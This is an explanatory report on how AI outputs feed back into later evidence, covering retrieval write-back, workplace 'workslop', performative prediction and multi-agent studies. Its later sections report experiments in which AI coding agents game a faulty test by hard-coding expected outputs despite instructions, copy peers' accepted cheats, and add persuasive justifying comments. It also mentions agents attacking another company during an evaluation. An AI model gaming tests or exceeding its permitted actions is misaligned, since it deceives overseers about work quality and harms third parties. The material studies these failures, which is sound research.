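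Saving everything more than tripled coverage, but coverage rises almost automatically as answers are saved. An answer usually shares its question's subject and much of its wording, so their embeddings tend to be close, and the system will retrieve the saved answer for similar questions. An answer about a football club's founding year raises coverage by the same amount whether or not it is correct.

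Large gains were easy on the three general-knowledge datasets because the starting collections gave 0% coverage without write-back. Coverage on Stack Overflow was already 81.3%, so the 20.3% average across the four datasets is not typical of any of them. Saving everything raised coverage to 99% on one of the general-knowledge datasets. The 500 added documents match the total number of questions per dataset, including the 100 reserved for testing, so the system may have retrieved saved answers to some of the test questions themselves.

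The fall in citation quality is more worrying. It may have happened because saved answers pushed the original documents out of the search results, but the experiment didn't test this. Checked write-back reduced citation quality less, but still scored far below the system that saved nothing.

### What the three checks measure

An answer had to pass these checks before the system saved it:

1. *Grounding.* A separate language model estimates, for each sentence in the answer, the probability that at least one of the retrieved documents supports it. The average must be at least 0.65.
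2. *Attribution.* The software checks that the documents the answer cites are among those the search returned.
3. *Novelty.* The answer's similarity to its nearest match in the collection must be no higher than 0.90, which keeps out near-copies.

The grounding check averages the sentence scores, so an answer can pass with a few unsupported sentences. If seven of an answer's ten sentences each score 0.95 and the other three score zero, the average is 0.665 and the answer passes. The attribution check doesn't establish that a cited document contains the claim, and many of the documents cited for the irrigation figures didn't contain them.

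The retailer's April summary could pass all three checks. The March review supports the claim that the courier is at fault, the summary cites that review, and the details about April make the text new. The checks compare an answer with what is already in the source pool, so they can keep out an invented claim but not one that an earlier document also makes.

Chinthala also didn't measure how many of the saved answers were true, so the experiment can't show that checked write-back is safe. A single author ran it on a model with only three billion parameters and did not follow the collection over a long period, and the results varied greatly between datasets. The experiment is reasonable evidence that indiscriminate saving can damage citations, but weak evidence about how a large company's assistant would behave after a year.

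Zhang and Li (2026) explain in *ConsistencyGate* why novelty is a poor guide to truth. If a source gives Alice's graduation year as 2012, the false claim that she graduated in 2015 is as new and relevant as the correct one. Their software asks a model five times to score how strongly the source supports a claim, then saves the claim if the scores average at least 0.7 out of 1.

They tested it on claims of which half were false. With short, clear synthetic texts, only 1.2% of the saved claims were false. When they planted claims in two sets of real conversations, 34% and 37% of the saved claims were false. In the first set, the software also rejected 42% of the correct claims. The tests on real conversations used only 50 and 41 pairs of claims, but they suggest that a support check works much less well on ordinary conversation than on short, clear text.

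### Using sources from outside the loop

A write-back system is safer if it works from original documents instead of its own answers. *WRITEBACK-RAG* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this and also uses questions with known answers. It first finds questions that the model answers better with retrieved documents than without them, then tests each document separately to see which ones help. A model that is not given the known answer then merges the useful documents into a short encyclopedia-style passage.

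The system keeps these passages in a separate index, so a company could delete them all without changing the original documents. Lu and colleagues tested the system in 48 combinations of models, search methods and datasets. Performance improved in every one, by 2.14 percentage points on average.

Unlike Chinthala's checks, known answers provide evidence from outside the loop. But the method needs many of them, and the retailer has none for its sofas until someone inspects the parcels. Lu and colleagues also built the collection only once, so they didn't test what happens when a system repeatedly rewrites its own passages.

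Another approach is to let AI write and maintain an internal wiki. Ming, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval as Reasoning*, describe a system from Tencent, the Chinese technology company, that turns documents into linked pages with references to their sources. Software looks for errors after each batch of new pages and records them in an "Error Book". For each one, the system:

- works out a likely cause, such as generalising too far from a source;
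- adds a rule to the instructions for writing later pages;
- repairs the affected page and later checks whether the error has returned.

On three sets of questions that required combining facts from several documents, the wiki scored 2.0 to 8.1 points higher than the best competing method. Broken links made up 29–64% of the errors the system detected, depending on the collection, and badly formed references made up another 19–28%. Software finds such errors easily, so these shares don't mean that false claims were rare.

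The wiki would also have trouble catching the retailer's mistake. It checks for claims their sources don't support and for contradictions between pages. If the manager added the March and April summaries as sources, every page would agree that the courier was at fault. The system would need to trace that claim back to the complaints and detect that a bad label would explain them equally well.

| System | What it saves | What it checks against |
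|---|---|---|
| Chinthala | Its own answers | Documents retrieved for the answer |
| Zhang and Li | Claims from conversations | The source text or stored memories |
| Lu and colleagues | Passages merged from original documents | Questions with known answers |
| Ming and colleagues | Wiki pages based on original documents | Cited sources and other pages |

### Low-quality AI work in real offices

Nobody seems to have measured what share of the documents on company drives are AI-written. The best workplace data concern *workslop*, AI-generated work that looks polished but leaves the recipient to do the real thinking. *Why People Create AI “Workslop”* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026) reports a survey of 1,150 full-time US employees. 41% could recall receiving a specific piece of workslop that affected their work, and 53% admitted to sending colleagues unhelpful or low-quality AI work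 at least some of the time. One in ten said at least half of the AI-generated work they sent was like this.

Recipients in the same survey estimated that 15.4% of the work they received was workslop, according to BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*. Fortune (2025) reports that just under half of it passed between peers, while 18% of respondents had received some from people they manage and 16% from managers or others above them. Workslop from a manager may be the most likely to become official, because the person who would normally approve the document wrote it.

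Recipients spent an average of one hour and 56 minutes dealing with each piece. Based on people's salaries, the researchers estimated the cost at $186 a month per affected employee. In a company of 10,000 where 41% are affected, that comes to about $9.1 million a year.

These figures are rough because they depend on people's memories of how long a task took. BetterUp also sells coaching to companies, so it benefits if managers think they have a problem. ITPro's *Why AI 'workslop' is bad for employees and costs businesses millions* cites a survey by the software company Zapier in which employees spent four and a half hours a week, or over 19 hours a month, fixing AI mistakes. The two surveys seem to measure different things, since people also fix mistakes in AI work they requested themselves.

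People mostly gave their workload as the reason for sending workslop. Niederhoffer and colleagues found that employees felt overstretched, and 41% said their leaders encouraged them to use AI without giving detailed instructions. People who felt competent with AI tools and in control of them were half as likely to produce workslop. That may be because skill improves the work, or because people with manageable jobs have time to learn the tools.

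The survey can count only workslop that someone noticed. It would have missed the March review, because the manager thought it was a good summary. A document that everyone finds useless may also be less dangerous than one that everyone believes, since people are less likely to reuse it. But if nobody deletes it, the assistant can still retrieve it, with no record of the recipient's annoyance.

### Evidence of errors coming back

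Few accounts describe the full loop in a real workplace. In TechTarget's *AI slop*, Adnan Masood, chief AI architect at the technology company UST, describes teams that let AI draft help pages and internal reference articles, published them, and fed them back into their retrieval systems. Within a month, according to Masood, those systems were returning the AI text instead of trusted company knowledge. This is close to what happened at the retailer, but it is one person's account, with no figures and no specific error to trace.

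In a smaller example from Niederhoffer and colleagues, an employee noticed that their performance review didn't sound like their manager and that it reused material from their self-evaluation. If the company filed both documents, a later reader could mistake them for two separate opinions of the employee. The example doesn't show whether anything in the review was wrong.

Holweg and Davenport, two management professors, argue that such problems add up to "knowledge decay", in which poor AI work gradually makes a company's information less reliable. The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside* (2026) points out that controlled studies haven't tested this. The idea is plausible, but a survey of wasted hours can't show whether anyone reused the bad documents.

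*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) describes a simulation of a related problem in medicine, in which models trained on the previous generation's output for four generations. Their hospital discharge summaries became less usable and needed more revision by doctors, and information about rare conditions disappeared. Each generation trained only on AI text, so the conditions were much harsher than in a hospital that keeps its old records and sees new patients every day.

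Field evidence also suggests that AI can help organisations learn. NYU Stern's *Research Highlights* describes a study of a healthcare system that was among the first to adopt generative AI. The technology greatly expanded how staff searched for ideas and shared knowledge, but only where the organisation had the right structures, processes and skills.

There are no long-run field measurements of the loop. A company could start by logging which files its assistant retrieves for each answer and which answers people save. If 200 saved summaries led directly to 60 later ones that repeated their claims, the loop gain would be at most about 0.3, because some of the 60 might have made the same claims anyway. To estimate how many, the company could hide a random half of its saved summaries from the assistant for a few months and see how often their claims still came up.

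## When acting on an answer changes the later evidence

A log of saved files would miss much of an answer's effect, because people also act on answers. If the retailer's manager believes the March review, the retailer might cancel a planned check of the labelling software and start timing the courier's drivers instead. By summer its records would hold plenty of data on drivers and none on labels. Even if every figure were accurate, the assistant would have little chance of discovering the postcode errors.

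Acting on an answer can change the later evidence in three ways:

- *The answer makes itself true.* The manager cuts the courier's fee as a penalty, the courier gives the work to its least experienced drivers, and sofas start arriving late because of the courier.
- *The answer hides the evidence against it.* Without the label check, nobody records the misprints.
- *The answer defeats itself.* The assistant warns that Saturday's deliveries will be late, the manager hires a second van, and they arrive on time. The warning was useful, but in the records it looks like a mistake.

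### Retraining on data that the model has changed

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) mathematically analyzes predictions that influence their own outcomes. In one example, a bank charges a high interest rate to people it considers likely to default. The high rate makes repayment harder, so more of them default.

Here the training data depend on the model, unlike in ordinary machine learning. *D*(*θ*) is the data that result when people act on the predictions of a model with settings *θ*. Retraining means choosing the settings that best fit *D*(*θ*), deploying the new model, and repeating this with the data that follow. A *stable point* is a model that retraining leaves unchanged, because its settings already best fit the data that result from its use.

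The paper illustrates this with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic works for sofas. Suppose 70% of sofas on a difficult route arrive late when the manager has no forecast. The assistant starts forecasting the share that will be late, and the manager moves experienced drivers away from routes with bad forecasts. Each percentage point of forecast above 50% makes another 0.2% of the sofas late:

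*q* = 70 + 0.2(*p* − 50),

where *p* is the forecast and *q* the actual share, both in percent. Each retraining sets the new forecast to the last actual share.

| Times retrained | Forecast | Actually late |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 70% |
| 1 | 70% | 74% |
| 2 | 74% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 74.8% | 74.96% |
| Stable point | 75% | 75% |

The gap between the forecast and 75% shrinks to a fifth of its size each time. At the stable point, the forecast matches the records exactly, although five of those 75 percentage points exist only because of the forecast.

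Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*.

Here *ε* limits how far the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. The other two numbers describe the *loss*, the score that training is designed to minimise. *γ* is the least the loss curves upwards around its best fit, and *β* limits how fast its slope changes when the model or the data change. For a forecast of an average, scored by squared error, *γ*/*β* is 1, so the condition is that a one-point change in the forecast moves the outcome by less than one point. On the sofa route, the outcome moves by 0.2 points.

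Above that limit, retraining can fail to settle, or its result can depend on the first forecast. Suppose half the sofas would be late without a forecast, and each point the forecast is above or below 50% moves the share of late sofas 1.5 points in the same direction. Retraining then takes a first forecast of 52% to 100% in eight rounds, while a first forecast of 48% falls to zero.

Strongly self-defeating forecasts never settle. In another of the paper's examples, a forecast below 50% guarantees that the event happens, and any other forecast guarantees that it doesn't. A forecast of 50% has the smallest error, but it is still wrong because the event then never happens. A navigation app could get close to this. If it tells every driver that a road will be clear, the road fills up. After retraining, it predicts a jam and the road empties, so the next retraining leads it to predict a clear road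 again.

### Why a stable forecast can be a bad one

On the sofa route, the stable forecast of 75% has an average squared error of 0.1875. A forecast of 83% would have a slightly lower error, 0.1833, even though only 77% of the sofas would then be late. The error falls because the outcome becomes more predictable when more sofas are late.

So the best forecast by this measure is inaccurate and makes deliveries worse. If the retailer wanted as few late sofas as possible on this route, the assistant should forecast zero. The manager would then send the good drivers, and 60% of the sofas would be late. Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable point and the best-scoring model are close together when predictions have little influence on the data, but their result is about prediction error, not whether anyone wants the outcome.

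When forecasts have more influence on outcomes, retraining can lead to the worst possible forecast, as *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows. For example, suppose half the sofas on a route would be late without a forecast, and each point the forecast moves away from 50% moves lateness by 0.7 points in the same direction. Retraining always ends at 50%, where the squared error is 0.25. A forecast of zero would make only 15% of the sofas late and cut the error to 0.15. Retraining will never lead the assistant to that forecast, because it has no data from a month in which it forecast zero.

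### Competency traps

People can get stuck in a similar way through practice. *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) describes the *competency trap*, in which an organisation gets decent results from an inferior method, so it keeps practising that method and never gets good enough at a better one to benefit from it.

Suppose the assistant recommends planning delivery routes in a spreadsheet, and after a year the staff can plan 20 deliveries an hour. Specialised software would eventually let them plan 30, but they would manage only 14 in the first month and improve by 2 a month after that. If their manager tries the software for three months, the staff reach 18 an hour and the manager goes back to the spreadsheet. The software would have caught up in month four and made up for the earlier losses by the end of month seven. An assistant summarising the trial would correctly report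 that the spreadsheet was faster.

Levitt and March say that a trap is unlikely to last if the alternative is much better, and that learning the new method quickly also helps. AI could therefore get people out of traps as well as into them. If it doubled how fast staff learned the software, they would reach 22 an hour in the third month, and the software would be ahead when the trial ended. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) offers some evidence of this among programmers. It finds that developers' use of AI is associated with trying new *libraries* (packages of ready-made code) and new combinations of them.

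Fang and Denrell (2021) argue in *Competition Shifting Leadership and Industrial Progress* that when every firm in an industry copies a long-standing leader, they all improve, but the industry loses useful practices that only the weaker firms had. An assistant that recommends the leader's methods to every firm might have the same effect.

### The feature that ChatGPT made up

The clearest documented case of an AI answer becoming true comes from Soundslice, a music service whose scanner turns photographs of sheet music into notation that users can play and edit. *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists* (Holovaty, 2025), written by one of its developers, reports that over a few months the scanner's error logs filled with screenshots of ChatGPT conversations containing ASCII tablature, a way of writing guitar music with ordinary keyboard characters. ChatGPT had been telling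 people to create a Soundslice account and import the tablature to hear it played, although Soundslice had never supported this.

The company considered disclaimers, but built the importer instead and changed the scanner's on-screen text to mention it. Holovaty was glad to add something useful but uneasy about developing features "in response to misinformation".

This is most of a loop. A wrong answer led users to act, their uploads became evidence of demand, and the company changed its product. The account doesn't show whether ChatGPT's later answers drew on the change, and ChatGPT was already giving the answer without it. The account is also weak evidence of how often this happens, since a company that ignores a made-up feature has no reason to write about it.

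Language models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) notes that attackers can register the invented names. A programmer who later follows the same advice would install the attacker's code.

### Do coding assistants make popular software more popular?

InfoQ's *GitHub Data Shows AI Tools Creating "Convenience Loops"* (2026) describes a loop proposed by GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. In the proposed loop, AI makes a language easy to use, more developers adopt it, their code becomes training data, and AI gets better at that language. To confirm the whole loop, researchers would have to show that assistants favour popular tools, that this changes what developers choose, and that the resulting code makes later assistants favour those tools more.

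The evidence that assistants favour popular tools is good, at least for older models. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (Gu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 3,011 programming problems in nine languages. The strongest, DeepSeek-V3, solved 79.8% in Python but only 24.3% in Erlang and 20.8% in Racket, two much less common languages. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) let eight models choose their own tools. For new projects where speed mattered and Python was a poor fit, the models still used Python in 58% of cases and never used Rust, a faster language. Neither study followed developers, and Gu and colleagues say they can't separate what AI adds from the advantages popular languages already had.

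The best-known evidence about developers' choices is the rise of TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript. GitHub, which sells a coding assistant, reported in *Octoverse* (2025) that TypeScript use on its site grew 66% in a year, making it the site's most-used language in August 2025. But *Octoverse* also mentions that nearly every major toolkit for building web pages now sets up new projects in TypeScript by default, which could explain much of the rise without AI.

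Newer figures from GitHub, reported in @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026), are mixed. TypeScript was the main language in 35% of new projects with signs of AI agents and 24% of those without. The gap was nearly as large among projects from before 2026 (27% against 17%), so it may partly reflect the kind of work people give to agents. Agents chose from a narrower range of languages when nobody named one. But Rust, which the older models never picked, grew fastest, and its number of contributors doubled in a year.

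Agents in real projects also use a wide range of libraries. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 code changes proposed by agents and found 3,988 different external libraries. In the earlier tests, each model had used fewer than 40 across hundreds of tasks. This is weaker counter-evidence than it looks, because only 1.3% of the changes added a new library, so the agents were probably mostly using libraries that people had already chosen.

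Nobody seems to have measured whether the resulting code makes later assistants favour popular tools more. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026) provides an indirect test. It examined whether lasting advantages mattered more, relative to luck, in package developers' success after ChatGPT's release, and detected no effect. The share due to lasting advantage rose by 0.088, compared with 0.060 in a group at the same career stage before the AI era, but the study could have missed a change of up to about 0.23. The convenience loop is therefore plausible, with good evidence for one link and suggestive evidence for another.

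### Evidence that stops appearing

Hidden evidence is harder to document because the records that would show it don't exist. Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, is a partial exception. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) report in *The Customer Is the Builder* that new questions fell from a peak of 207,000 a month in March 2014 to 986 in September 2026. The decline began years before ChatGPT's release, but an earlier study they cite found a further drop after the release, compared with similar forums.

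When a programmer asked about a bug on Stack Overflow, others could post a better fix or point out that the accepted one didn't work, and anyone could read the exchange later. If the same programmer asks a chatbot, the failed suggestions stay in a private conversation. The chatbot's developer may be able to learn from them, but other developers and search tools can't.

Adopting an answer can also prevent a comparison with the alternatives. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, gave Anthropic's coding agent 2,430 open-ended requests. The most common single result was the agent writing its own code instead of picking an existing product, which happened in 12 of 20 tool categories. That may often be the right decision, but a team that accepts the code won't find out how an existing product would have performed.

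### When outcomes correct the answer

Users notice some wrong answers as soon as they try them. In Gu and colleagues' tests, when Gemini 2.5 Flash failed a Racket problem, the code didn't compile 88% of the time, so a programmer would have known within seconds. But the programmer might switch to Python instead of fixing the code, which would add to Python's lead.

It is harder to correct an answer from its outcomes when almost any choice would have worked. If demand for sofas is booming, the retailer will have a good year whichever courier it uses, and the manager may credit the decision to punish the old courier. Levitt and March call this kind of mistake *superstitious learning*.

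### Getting the missing evidence back

The most reliable remedy is to leave a random sample of cases unchanged. Suppose the retailer moves its 1,000 monthly deliveries to a new courier, and the share of late sofas falls from 20% to 12%. The new courier could have caused the drop, but so could an update to the labelling software in the same month. If the manager had kept a random 250 sofas with the old courier, about 20% of them would still be late if the courier was the cause, but only about 12% if the software was. If the courier was the cause, the manager would have a better than 80% chance of detecting the difference between the couriers at the usual 5% significance level.

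If the new courier is better, this comparison will make about 20 more sofas arrive late. Holding back only 100 would reduce that number to eight, but the test would then detect the difference little more than half the time. The manager could test the route forecasts in the same way, by assigning drivers without the forecasts on randomly chosen days. Lateness would be 70% on those days and 75% on the others, so the manager would learn that the forecasts themselves cause the extra five percentage points.

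Sometimes the missing evidence concerns an option that the AI rejected. A bank that turns down everyone its model considers risky never learns which of them would have repaid. To test the model, it could lend to 100 of them, chosen at random, at its ordinary interest rate, since a high rate would itself cause some defaults. If 30 defaulted at a loss of £1,000 each, the test would cost the bank £30,000, less the interest from the other 70.

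Trying other options also takes time away from getting better at the current one, as James March pointed out. A trial that ends too early can mislead. In the route-planning example, a three-month trial would have been worse than none, because it would have given the manager figures in favour of the spreadsheet. For software, AI agents may greatly reduce the effort of exploring, because a team can have an agent build the same small feature with two different libraries and compare them.

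A comparison group doesn't always work. If half the drivers in a city ignore the navigation app, they still sit in the traffic it causes, so the app affects both groups. In medicine, holding back a treatment that probably works may be unacceptable. The records also have to identify the randomly chosen cases. Otherwise, next year the retailer's assistant may take the 250 sofas that stayed with the old courier as evidence that the manager trusted that courier.

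## How accepted work spreads through teams of AI agents

An *AI agent* is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a file editor. When several agents share a project, each reads what the others have submitted before adding its own work, and often sees which submissions passed a check. This is much like the loop on the retailer's shared drive, but a round can end as soon as the agents finish their work, and software can log everything each agent saw. Researchers can also rerun a round with one word changed, which they can't do with a company's history.

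In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used teams of AI agents to study *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments, fixing the design and predictions of each in advance. The experiments covered 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked.

### A test that honest code can't pass

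Every agent received a programming problem and a file of tests, one of which was wrong. Suppose the code should add two numbers, and one test expects 2 + 3 to equal 6. Correct code returns 5 and fails that test. An agent can cheat by adding a line that returns 6 whenever the inputs are 2 and 3. Agents were told not to do this, and to write "ABORT" and explain the problem if they couldn't complete the task.

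Teams also had a shared record, a file containing the code each teammate submitted in the previous round. In most experiments, software labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Because of the faulty test, the software accepted cheats and rejected correct code.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. After that, among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

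That gap may overstate the effect of seeing a cheat, because the teams produced those cheats themselves, and some problems may have made every agent that worked on them more likely to cheat. For a fairer comparison, Vaid controlled what the record contained in a later experiment. One accepted cheat still raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used for most of the experiments. The rate rose from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra.

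### Permission or a method

An accepted cheat could spread because other agents infer from it that cheating is allowed, or because they learn from it how to cheat. The retailer's manager files a summary because it sounds right, but these agents copied something they had been explicitly told not to do.

The best evidence that permission leads agents to cheat comes from agents that had no cheat to copy. The team instructions included a sentence saying the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and weren't given the sentence.

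Changing only the label on a cheat also changed how often agents copied it. When Vaid added a line saying an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning, but a model's stated reasons can leave out what influenced it, so the label experiments are stronger evidence.

But the copying rate was still high, at 68%, after the cheat lost its approval, and most agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected" from the start. This suggests that seeing how to cheat also matters. In another experiment, Vaid showed unattributed code for a successful cheat to agents working alone. Twelve of 60 cheated, compared with 4 of 60 that didn't see the code. Attributing the code to an accepted teammate made no difference.

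Agents may also cheat because they learn that honest work fails. When the record showed six honest teammates whose code had failed the faulty test, 14% of agents cheated, even though they had not seen anyone cheat or any work approved. None cheated when the record was empty.

### Reviewers and warnings

Cheating can spread between agents even when a strict reviewer rejects it. Vaid had another AI agent read each submission, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents (34%) who then saw it cheated, compared with 7% of agents who cheated when working alone in the first experiment.

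Vaid proposes testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread. Similarly, if the retailer discovers that the March review is wrong, deleting it may be safer than marking it "disproved", because the assistant could still find a marked review.

Warnings from honest teammates worked well if the system had not yet accepted the cheat. In one experiment with unlabelled code, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they got no warning, 12 did after one warning in the team chat, and 2 did after two. In another, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat was unlabelled, but 82% did if the record had labelled it "accepted".

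Developers can also warn agents before they start work. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead agents to pass them on through messages and memory files, such as a devotion to whales or a belief that AI should dominate people. A brief warning in an agent's standing instructions made the agent almost immune to such ideas. Harmful ideas generally spread less than harmless ones. The researchers consider the risk real but currently limited.

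### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating could spread from a single agent. Each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code.

The share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but ended at 12% when they posted warnings. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

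The neighbour figures don't show that each cheat came from a neighbour. Vaid didn't choose which agents would have cheating neighbours after the first one, and some agents cheated before any of their neighbours had. The result for warnings is firmer because Vaid decided which networks received them.

The cheating mostly didn't last once the record was gone. Vaid tested this in three ways:

- *Same conversation.* Agents who had seen an accepted cheat went on to a new problem with an empty record, and 70% of them cheated. The rate was 32% for agents whose first record had also been empty.
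- *Written notes.* A fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes. The rates were 39% and 32%, and with 168 agents per group, a gap that small could easily be chance.
- *Networks.* When the networks moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

The networks never labelled a cheat "accepted", so their result doesn't show whether accepted cheats would persist. And in ordinary software projects, old code usually stays where later agents can read it.

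In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked another company during an evaluation. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that agents cited their peers' actions as a reason to continue, though it isn't yet clear how strongly the behaviour spread between them.

### Which models copy, and when cheating grows

In Vaid's experiments, all the OpenAI models and two small open models cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 instead reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw one.

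Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found almost the opposite pattern in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They trained two small open models on programming problems with tests that were easy to trick until the models cheated, then showed other models code that the cheating models had written for different problems. After ten examples from one of the cheating models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in fewer than 1%. When GPT-5.5 failed at first and could try again, it cheated in about 25% of cases.

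The two studies used different model versions and different cheats, so they can't show which company's models are safer. They do show that a model's behavior in one test is a poor guide to how it will behave in another team.

Hu and colleagues also derive a condition for cheating to grow, which works much like loop gain. Suppose each agent reads *k* solutions that passed the tests, and a small share *x* of all passing solutions are cheats. The chance that an agent reads exactly one cheat is then about *kx*. Let *θ* be the chance that such an agent cheats successfully, and *u* the chance that an agent who has seen no cheats writes a passing solution. In the next round, the share of passing solutions that are cheats is about

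*x*′ = (*kθ*/*u*)*x*.

Cheating therefore grows from a small start if *kθ*/*u* is above one. If agents read five solutions (*k* = 5) and *θ* is 10%, the value is 0.56 on easy problems that they solve 90% of the time (*u* = 0.9), and cheating dies out. On hard problems that they solve 30% of the time (*u* = 0.3), the value is 1.67 and cheating spreads. The agents are no more willing to cheat on hard problems, but they produce fewer honest solutions, so cheats make up a larger share of the total.

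In the experiments, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats as agents passed code along a chain, when measured across the full set of problems. On problems that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved no more than half the time, one kind of cheat became more common along Gemini's chains, even after the model that introduced the cheat had left. Code comments justifying the cheat also became more frequent and more persuasive as the chain went on.

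In Vaid's task, correct code never passes the tests, so *u* is zero and every accepted solution is a cheat. The task is therefore good for studying how cheating spreads, but poor for estimating how often it would spread in a project whose tests mostly work.

An agent can also get more work when its cheats are accepted. Hu and colleagues had coordinating agents assign tasks based partly on how often each coder had passed the tests. Several coordinators chose the cheating model more often than an honest version of it. Most AI reviewers also accepted more cheats when they could see that the code had passed the tests.

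### Agreement taken as proof

When agents discuss a question instead of writing code, their agreement can have a similar effect to an "accepted" label. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested this with four small open models. Each model answered a question, saw answers from six simulated peers, and answered again. The models changed 15.6% of their correct answers to wrong ones when the peers were split, and 62.9% when the peers all gave the same wrong answer. When the peers all gave the correct answer, the share of wrong answers that the models corrected rose less, from 32.7% to 51.5%. This may be partly because the questions a model got wrong at first were probably harder.

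Models may adopt a repeated wrong answer even when it isn't attributed to a peer. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, showed six small open models six lines that each gave the same wrong answer, with no source. The models then abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers, compared with 10.3% when the researchers only asked them to double-check. Attributing the lines to six numbered people lowered the figure to 57.4%, while attributing them to a panel of expert professors raised it to 79.4%.

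Repetition wasn't necessary either. In a smaller test with two of the models, a single unattributed line changed 91.6% of correct answers, while six named speakers changed 62.7%. A system that counts how many agents agree could therefore be counting agents that all reacted to the same sentence in a shared file.

Other experiments find much less conformity. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open models the same wrong answer from seven peers. The models adopted it in 13.3% of trials, and in 6.7% when they reasoned step by step first. The tasks and prompts differed from Hu and Qu's, so neither figure is a general rate of conformity.

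Irrelevant labels also affected the models' answers. When Soffer and colleagues assigned a model to "Group Blue", it adopted a wrong answer 16.4% of the time if its peers were also blue and 4.2% if they were green. The colours provide no evidence about who is right, so part of the models' response to agreement can't come from weighing evidence. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the difference to about three percentage points.

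Stronger models can also give too little weight to a fact that only one agent knows. At the retailer, all four agents might have read the complaints about the courier, while only one has seen the photograph of the misprinted label. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of this in which groups of four Claude agents chose between two options, such as two investments. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, but individual agents knew other facts that should have decided the choice.

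Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so 17–36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. More capable models did better, but even the best groups lost information that one of their members had.

Copies of the same model can also agree without persuading one another. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, and 18 gave their branch of the code the same name.

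### Texts that AI systems relay

Agents also pass on summaries, and each summary can lose information that the next agent cannot recover. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, studied this with a version of the telephone game. They gave a text to Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash and asked it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model received the result with the same instruction, and so on for 100 steps. They repeated each chain 100 times.

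| Text | Measure | Start | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| News article about libraries | Details kept | 26 | 8.8 |
| The same article | Length in words | 195 | about 50 |
| Ten texts about sweeteners | Range of assertiveness (0–10 scale) | 4.81 | 0.60 |
| Text about data privacy | Viewpoints kept | 3 | 0.91 |
| Post expressing disgust | Still read as disgust | 100% | 4% |

The sweetener texts made the same factual claims with very different degrees of confidence, from "speculative" to "mathematical fact", but they all ended up sounding moderately confident. As a result, readers could tell little from the final wording about how sure the original author had been.

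In the library article, the city's name survived every time, and amounts of money and other quantities lasted well. Quotations, percentages and hedges mostly disappeared within a few steps. If agents relayed the retailer's March summary, the mention of the courier would probably last longer than the word "probable".

In chains where the model relayed several arguments about a policy together, the more persuasive ones survived better. Arguments for and against the policy generally survived about equally. Weaker arguments lost much more when the model relayed them with others than when it relayed them alone.

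Some of this loss comes from the design, because the instruction to share "the important parts" means leaving details out at every step. Few real texts go through 100 summaries, and other models might behave differently. But most of the details in the library article disappeared in the first 20 steps, so shorter chains could also lose many details.

When the model finally rewrote the text for a human reader, it restored almost none of the missing details. It also changed the tone of some posts. After 100 steps, 96% of the anxious posts still read as anxious, but only 27% did after the rewrite, and most of the others sounded hopeful.

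Ghafouri and Ferrara then gave people either the original texts or the relayed ones, with about 200 participants for each type of text. Readers of the original library article answered 81% of factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for readers of the relayed version. Those who read the relayed version could partly tell that something was missing, since they rated it as less informative. For a text about whether a university should host a controversial speaker, ratings of how fairly it presented both sides fell from 6.5 out of 7 for the original to 4.5 for the relayed version.

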